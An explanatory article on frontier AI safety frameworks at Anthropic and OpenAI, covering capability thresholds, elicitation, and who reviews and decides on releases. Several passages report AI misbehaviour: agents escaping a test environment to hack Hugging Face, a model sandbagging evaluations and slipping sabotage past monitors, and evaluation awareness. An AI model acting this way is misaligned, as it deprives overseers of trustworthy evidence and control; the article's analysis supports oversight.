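# Frontier safety frameworks: who reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities, and how independent it is

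## What are frontier safety frameworks, and why does independent evidence matter?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it tests for them, and commits to a response if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework.

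Frontier safety frameworks address extreme dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they have to test it after training. This is why the frameworks have an if-then form. For example, if a dangerous-capability evaluation (a test of whether the model could help cause severe harm) shows that the model can give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who is trying to make a weapon, then the developer needs stronger safeguards. The level of ability that triggers this response is called the capability threshold. Safeguards include training the model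 to refuse, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitoring users, and securing the model against theft.

For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and said that the designation called for stronger safeguards.

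The weakness in this arrangement is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it, read the results and decided what to do, while also selling the model. In this case the company reported bad news about its own product. But when a developer places a model below the threshold, outsiders have little evidence to check that judgment against, because what the public knows about these risks comes mainly from the companies, as ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

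### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which it graded four kinds of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy) from low to critical. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or below, and would develop a model further only at "high" or below. OpenAI called these gradations speculative.

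Publishing a frontier safety framework became something like an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are weaker on outside involvement. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate" and share with trusted bodies what they cannot make public. They should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, which a company could do by stating that none take part.

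OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added separate reports on safeguards. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads these reports before advising the leadership. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic stopped making that commitment unilaterally in Version 3.0, released in February 2026. Its reason, repeated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay only in defined circumstances, such as when it clearly leads every competitor. Otherwise it relies on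 public goals and on periodic risk reports, in which it makes its case for how large the risks of its models are. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework again. GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that rest partly on these frameworks.

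### One piece of evidence, from test to decision

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model could break into company networks. It builds 100 practice networks and decides that any model breaking into 50 or more counts as dangerous and needs stronger safeguards before release.

Someone at the company has already made the most important choice, which is what threat to focus on. If the likelier danger is a model that tricks employees into revealing their passwords, tests on the practice networks will not reveal it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this early planning determines which impacts get attention, which tools assessors use and how much risk they accept. It also notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

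The developer must also design the test. The practice networks may be harder than real ones or contain the wrong kinds of flaw, and setting the line at 50 is a judgment call. Fixing tests in advance limits a developer's discretion, but the tests become outdated. Anthropic chose flexibility in October 2024. It replaced prespecified evaluations with a duty to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms. It also dropped a required safety margin between current models and the threshold, because the science could not support a precise figure. Both reasons are decent, but the change lets the developer choose a test after it has learned something about the model.

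Then the testers have to get the model to do its best, which the field calls elicitation. They write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time, or train the model further on the task. They also decide how many attempts it gets. Suppose that Model A has a 20% chance of breaking into any given network on each attempt. Its chance of getting in at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^*k*. Suppose also that a little work on the prompts would raise the 20% to 30%. Model B, by contrast, has a 50% chance against 40 of the networks and no chance against the other 60.

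| Expected number of networks breached, out of 100 | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary prompts | 20 | 49 | 59 | 89 |
| Model A, better prompts | 30 | 66 | 76 | 97 |
| Model B | 20 | 35 | 38 | 40 |

Model A is rated safe when it gets three attempts and ordinary prompts, but a fourth attempt or an afternoon spent improving the prompts puts it over the threshold. Model B stays under the threshold however many attempts it gets, yet both models score 20 on a single attempt. The right number of attempts to test depends on the attacker. An attacker who would be detected after one failure gets only one attempt, while one who can fail unnoticed gets hundreds. A developer may therefore have an honest reason to report a single attempt.

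Such gaps do occur. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques: best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. OpenAI's 2023 framework set a stricter standard. The company would test a "worst known case", meaning versions of the model that it had specially trained for the misuse in question and stripped of safeguards. This standard covers only known techniques, and an attacker may later find one that the testers had not thought of.

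Scoring requires judgment. Suppose the company settles on three attempts and Model A breaches 49 of 100 networks, but an engineer then finds that bugs in the test software caused 8 of the 51 failures. The score is 49% if those 8 count as failures, or 53% (49 out of 92) if they are discarded. Somebody also has to decide whether a break-in counts if the model set off an alarm on the way. Whoever makes these decisions usually knows the provisional score already.

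Developers must also judge whether test results mean that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its first warning about Astra, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments and concluded on August 6 only that it could not rule out the Critical level. In September, with more evidence, it said that Astra had met that level. Automated AI research is even harder to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for it, but conceded that confident denials were becoming difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the threshold. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow down and the overall pace stays level.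 Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that a level pace may well continue. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic is interpreting a threshold that governs its own models.

Informed readers can agree on the measurements and still reach different conclusions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's stock-market filing. The company based this on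 what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The write-up then condenses all of this. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports its tests and safeguards, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that it can contain little detail on how the results came about. For example, a card could truthfully state that Model A breached 20 of 100 networks. A reader who isn't told the number of attempts, the quality of the prompts or what happened to the eight buggy networks will find that result reassuring.

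Finally, an executive makes the decision using evidence that has been summarized twice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer determine whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the risk report must include a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks. A model can look safer than it is without anyone lying, if people who want to release it make a series of individually reasonable judgement calls that all lean towards calling it safe.

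### Four kinds of examiner

The people who check this evidence do at least four different jobs and catch different kinds of problems, but press reports and company statements tend to call them all "evaluators".

In the hypothetical case, the internal reviewer can read the raw logs, ask why the team stopped at three attempts, and delay the release, but is paid by the developer, which wants to sell the model.

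Outside testers get access to the model and run their own tests. One such tester is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. Outside testers may know a lot about the model but almost nothing about why the developer thinks it is safe. Their results also depend on the conditions they get. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for Astra, received four, and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

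An external reviewer examines the developer's argument and may never run a test. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the reviewer receives a private version of the risk report, then comments publicly on whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning holds, where it disagrees, and whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. METR did this job in November. Such a reviewer would notice that "20 of 100" rested on single attempts if the report or the company's answers disclosed it.

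Government evaluation institutes are public bodies that test frontier models. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They do much of what outside testers do, but they answer to a state and don't depend on developers for business. They may still need a developer's consent to test its models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the early access they had agreed to at a summit the previous autumn.

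One organisation can do several of these jobs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported in October that six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. This makes them embedded evaluators as well as reviewers.

### What independence can repair

Independence is a remedy for biased choices and selective reporting. A tester with no stake in the release can give Model A ten attempts and publish the 89. A reviewer with the full logs can report that the company ran ten attempts and published the result for only one. Both need access, time and the freedom to publish, but not a better science of testing than the developer has. The public also needs some way to judge whether they had all three. Even then, the public may still have to take the findings on trust. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's work on the pace of the company's research,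 and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, that this made the work harder for others to check. The public can then trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but it cannot follow the reasoning itself.

Having an independent tester run a weak test does not make it more reliable. If the practice networks do not resemble real ones, the tester will get the same misleading score as the developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks they become less accurate as systems become more complex.

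A model can also spoil the evidence if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperforms to hide a dangerous ability (sandbagging). If Model A recognised the practice networks and held back, it would score 20 whether the developer, SecureBio or a government institute ran the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of the company's August 2026 assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its policy, Anthropic also anticipates AI systems that do much of the research behind a risk assessment, in which case analysts would have to ask whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

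People disagree about how far this has already gone. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen sees "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal. Both may be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is worried about whether anyone will be able to repeat the check on later ones.

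## Who reviews the evidence inside a company, and who decides?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who review the evidence on a model are mostly employees, and the chief executive either makes the final decision or shares it with one colleague. Neither company normally needs a board vote to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds as of August 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Someone at each company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

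Anthropic and OpenAI have put their procedures in writing, so an outsider can work out how much power an internal reviewer has. That power depends on whether the reviewer reports to the people who want to release the model, whether the reviewer can stop the release, and whether overruled objections are recorded and made public.

### Anthropic: two people decide and the board hears afterwards

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The report, the internal criticism and whatever outside comments have arrived go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These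 two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of its board.

Attaching the criticism is the best feature of this procedure. It lets a director see, for example, that a staff biologist thought the weapons tests were too easy, even if the chief executive doesn't mention it. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish or answer the criticism, and the director reads it after the decision.

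Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) a lot of power. The RSO approves decisions on training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work gets enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets it in doubtful cases. The chief executive and the RSO make the final determination together, which probably means that a release needs approval from both and would give the RSO a veto. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them and no guarantee that an RSO who blocks a launch will keep the job.

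Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so new models come out in between. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only employees use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automated research. In its next risk report, Anthropic must discuss whether internal deployments that no earlier report covered still appear reasonable, but by then employees may have been using the models for months.

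The board and the Trust must approve a risk report themselves only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's models add to what other companies' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic's staff conclude that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that a determined user could get around the safeguards. If three competitors already sell models with the same ability and equally weak safeguards, Anthropic could argue that releasing a fourth adds little danger. That might be true, but all four companies can make the same argument about each other and use it to excuse almost any release. It therefore makes sense to require a second opinion from people who don't run the launch.

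However, Anthropic leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether the argument played a "major role", to the RSO, who is one of the two people who make the decision if there is no vote. There is also no vote if the chief executive and the RSO conclude that the risk is simply low, even if half of the internal critics disagree. Many contested cases will be of this kind. In November, for example, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had already crossed a threshold, and such a dispute doesn't by itself send the report to a vote.

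Anthropic strengthened the Trust in April 2026. Under version 3.2 of its policy, the Trust receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and can request an external review on its own initiative. The policy does not require Anthropic to hold a release until the external reviewer has finished.

A much larger group sees the evidence but doesn't make the decisions. Anthropic shares the complete risk report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has ordinary clearance. Before July 2026, the policy entitled all of those staff to the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The employees who receive the complete report are partly a check on the public version, since they can compare the two and complain if the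 redactions hide something important. However, they all work for Anthropic, and the policy doesn't require them to comment.

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one of the recipients must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and tell the board about the reports every quarter, including those it could not substantiate. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

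These channels are for reporting breaches of the rules. An engineer who thinks a report's conclusion is badly wrong has no breach to report if the specialists drafted the report, the critics commented and the two executives signed it. The outside reviewer that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check its compliance also looks only at whether the company followed its procedures. The engineer's objection belongs in the internal criticism, which goes to the board and the Trust and possibly to no one else.

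### OpenAI: advisers without a veto

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 15, 2025, sets out its procedure. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

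If the model has reached the High level, one step below Critical, it also needs a Safeguards Report. The staff who write it list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with protections, give evidence of how well they work, and estimate the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives.

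At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. That person can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who settles any question on which the group needs a final answer. OpenAI says the short terms keep perspectives fresh, but they also mean that a member who repeatedly opposes launches soon depends on the same leadership for reappointment.

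OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This preference makes the advice more likely to be practical, but it also makes it awkward for a reviewer to recommend delaying the whole launch.

OpenAI's board has more explicit power over individual decisions than Anthropic's does. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board is the only body in the framework that can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. But executives don't need its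 approval in advance, so this power is useful only if the committee learns of a problem early enough and is willing to act.

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the testing, its evaluations and its own reasoning for the decision, but it could do so without disclosing that the group had advised against release. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework under a separate company policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate it.

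The two companies also differ on marginal risk. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI doesn't need a vote to do this, whereas Anthropic would need two in the same situation.

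The law has added paperwork without changing who decides on a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. But the company refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a release.

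| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Do the reviewers work for those who decide? | Internal critics do | Yes, and leadership appoints them yearly |
| Can the reviewers stop a release? | Critics cannot; the RSO probably can | No |
| Does the board approve in advance? | Only if marginal risk plays a major role, and then together with the Trust | No, but it can reverse a decision |
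| Who can read an objection? | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | Leadership; the board committee if it asks; employees in summary if they ask |
| Must the company publish it? | No | No |

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. After concluding in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment.

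Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained detailed security requirements for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model got that far, but Astra arrived before it did. Constantin reported that OpenAI was by then revising the framework, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* said only that the company was looking to evolve it. OpenAI's final determination in September still used version 2's definition of the threshold, almost word for word.

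OpenAI responded by pausing only some of its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Some Astra training and testing could go ahead because it met the new requirements, but a significant number of other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

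Whether this complied with the framework depends on when Astra became a Critical model. OpenAI requires extra safeguards once it forecasts that a model will reach that level, but requires a halt only once the model has reached it. In August it had only a preliminary finding, so it could keep working under stricter controls. By September it had a finding and, by its own account, the required safeguards. This is a fair reading of the text, but OpenAI decided when the forecast became a finding, and it worked out what a Critical model required while a nearly finished one was waiting for release.

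The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

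Judging the safeguards was harder. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping), compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI had classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals. But since repeated attempts could get past the refusals, a reviewer would want to know how well those other layers worked.

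OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and planted forbidden targets to test whether Astra would attack them on its own initiative. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got certain acts of sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Monitoring was one of the main protections for this release, so somebody had to weigh Astra's good behaviour in tests against its ability to hide bad behaviour.

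On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A good internal reviewer would have raised this point before the launch, and one may have done so.

In its September announcement, OpenAI writes "we believe" that the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, name the person who accepted the remaining risk, or say whether the board's committee examined the case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes two people who oversee safety at the company, Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, explaining the extra precautions. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Readers can't tell from the announcement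 whether the advisory group was unanimous, split or overruled.

OpenAI gave staff further down the hierarchy more power to stop work than it gave the group that advises on releases, which can't delay a release. Help Net Security reported that if the company's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team on call can therefore interrupt a frontier training run on its own judgement.

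OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI cites this as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company also describes a stricter process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The process includes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September the company still called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

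The Safety Advisory Group's place in this process is less clear. According to the November post, determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. Under Version 2, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. Perhaps OpenAI now makes so many decisions at earlier stages that the group cannot review them all, or perhaps the group has lost some of its role as a check.

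### Should executives have the last word?

A good reason to leave the decision with executives is that they can order the work needed to make a model safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems, delay frontier research and add monitoring that it estimated would increase the computing cost of the monitored work by 20%. Only someone who controls budgets and engineers can order such changes. A safety committee with a veto but no budget could have blocked the release of Astra without being able to make it safer.

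Executives can also act quickly when a danger appears suddenly, and they know things about their models and security that outside directors would need weeks to learn. It is easier to hold one named person responsible than a committee whose members can blame each other. A committee that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products would also have reason to keep blocking releases. That would do harm too, because defenders can use a model like Astra to find flaws before attackers do.

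But investors and customers press the chief executive hardest to release the model, and the people who report its risks to the chief executive depend on the company for their careers. OpenAI's executives did pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so they are clearly able to stop. They paused training after agents had broken into another company, though, when the case for caution was unusually easy to make. The pause is weaker evidence of what happens when a worried reviewer has only an ambiguous test result and the launch is days away.

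The argument from accountability also requires that somebody can find out what the executive knew. If a chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group and the release goes badly, the board can ask for the record, but the public can only blame the company in general. OpenAI could leave the decision with its executives and publish the group's recommendation with each system card, removing sensitive details. Executives would then have to explain themselves when they disagreed. Reviewers might write more guardedly if they knew that outsiders would read their recommendations. Anthropic takes a smaller risk of the same kind when it sends internal criticism to its board and the Trust.

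Anthropic argues in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the company's own arguments are adequate.

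## When must a developer bring in an outside reviewer?

Developers usually don't have to bring in an outside reviewer. Anthropic has promised an outside review of a risk report only when two conditions are both met, and Anthropic judges the more important one. OpenAI has promised to use outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them. California requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. The European Union's code of practice has the strongest requirement, but it exempts developers who look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

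Developers sometimes bring in outside reviewers when they don't have to. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, although Anthropic's policy did not require the review. But a company can stop voluntary reviews when they become inconvenient, so it matters which reviews it has committed to.

### Anthropic's two conditions

In section 3.6 of version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that it will "work toward" comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports and calls the practice an experiment. The policy requires Anthropic to complete a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

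| | Significantly redacted | Not significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers a highly capable model** | Review is compulsory | Review is optional, unless the Trust requests one |
| **Covers no highly capable model** | Review is optional, unless the Trust requests one | Review is optional, unless the Trust requests one |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could double in speed, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause, so that even greater acceleration seems likely. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also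 double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

AI progress doubles in pace when one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing. These gains compound, so a year of doubled progress would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily achieve this, since they may still have to wait for chips.

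AI can therefore do much of a company's work before any model counts as highly capable. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Anthropic said this made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. GovAI called the standard for "highly capable" a very high bar when Anthropic introduced it in February.

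The definition also leaves out models that are dangerous for other reasons. Suppose a new model could replace the rare experts needed to design a novel pathogen, and Anthropic redacts most of the biology chapter in its risk report so that nobody can learn from it. The model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons and the public can't check the evidence, yet section 3.6 doesn't require a review. The public needs an outside reviewer most in biology, because there are good reasons not to publish the details.

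Anthropic may be fairly close to this situation. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that the company's models may significantly help people who want to make such weapons. The models didn't meet the threshold, which Anthropic had narrowed from models that "significantly help" such people to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

The condition on redactions is easier to meet. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this judgement, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. The Trust could therefore find a report significantly redacted even if both executives disagreed. It has no such power to decide whether a model is highly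 capable. For that condition, Anthropic writes only "if we conclude", and it leaves doubtful questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The redaction condition is sensible to a point, because people who can read the whole argument don't need someone else to read it for them. But it doesn't cover information that staff left out of the internal report. If they never mentioned a failed test, the public version will contain no redaction to mark the omission, and the public will have no reason to suspect that the test existed. An outside reviewer who could ask questions might discover it.

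This question became less hypothetical in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its early-warning threshold for automated research. The company based that finding on future models and its overall rate of progress, whereas section 3.6 applies the term "highly capable" to a particular model. The Responsible Scaling Officer could therefore argue that no current model qualifies. That reading would be strained, because under version 3.4 a doubling that Anthropic only expects can meet the threshold, and the company writes there that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. The next risk report, due by about February 2027, should show which reading Anthropic has adopted.

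In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request a review, which could fill many of these gaps. The Trust can ask for a review of a whole report or particular sections, regardless of what the models can do or how little Anthropic has redacted, and Anthropic must then arrange one. In the pathogen example, the Trust could ask for an outside specialist to review the biology chapter. But the policy allows such a review to be private, so the public might never learn what the specialist thought.

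The Next Web reported that the Trust had not used this power by mid-August. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees should at least request a review of the next report. That would be an easy way to show that the power is real. The trustees may see little need while METR is reviewing Anthropic's reports anyway, but a review requested by the Trust would fall under section 3.6, whose terms are better for the reviewer than those METR has sometimes worked under.

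### What happens in a review

Anthropic must give the risk report to the external reviewer within one week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. It then asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days of receiving the report. If both steps take the full time, the comments appear 37 days after the directors received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust review the report, and that it may require this later. Directors could then read the reviewer's objections alongside the company's argument, while those objections might still influence a decision.

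A month gives the reviewer little time but is still a long wait for the public. The August report ran to 186 pages by thezvi's count and described Anthropic's models and practices as of July 15. METR's review of the section on misalignment came out on October 20, 97 days after that date. A careful reviewer may well need that long, but readers who want to know about the latest model could be reading about the previous one.

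The reviewer sees much more of the report than the public does. Anthropic can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, such as its right to treat a document's contents as confidential. It can't withhold a passage just because the passage is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering the reviewer's questions. Section 3.6 doesn't give the reviewer a right to see raw test results, interview staff or run new tests, so the reviewer depends on what Anthropic wrote and what it is willing to explain.

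Since July 2026, the policy has made clear that Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers as long as at least one of them reads each section, so no one has to read the whole report. This makes sense because few people are experts on both viruses and sabotage by AI systems. The danger is that no one with the right expertise checks an important assumption. For example, a biologist might accept that the company's monitoring catches dangerous requests, while the reviewer best able to judge whether a model could evade that monitoring is reading a different section.

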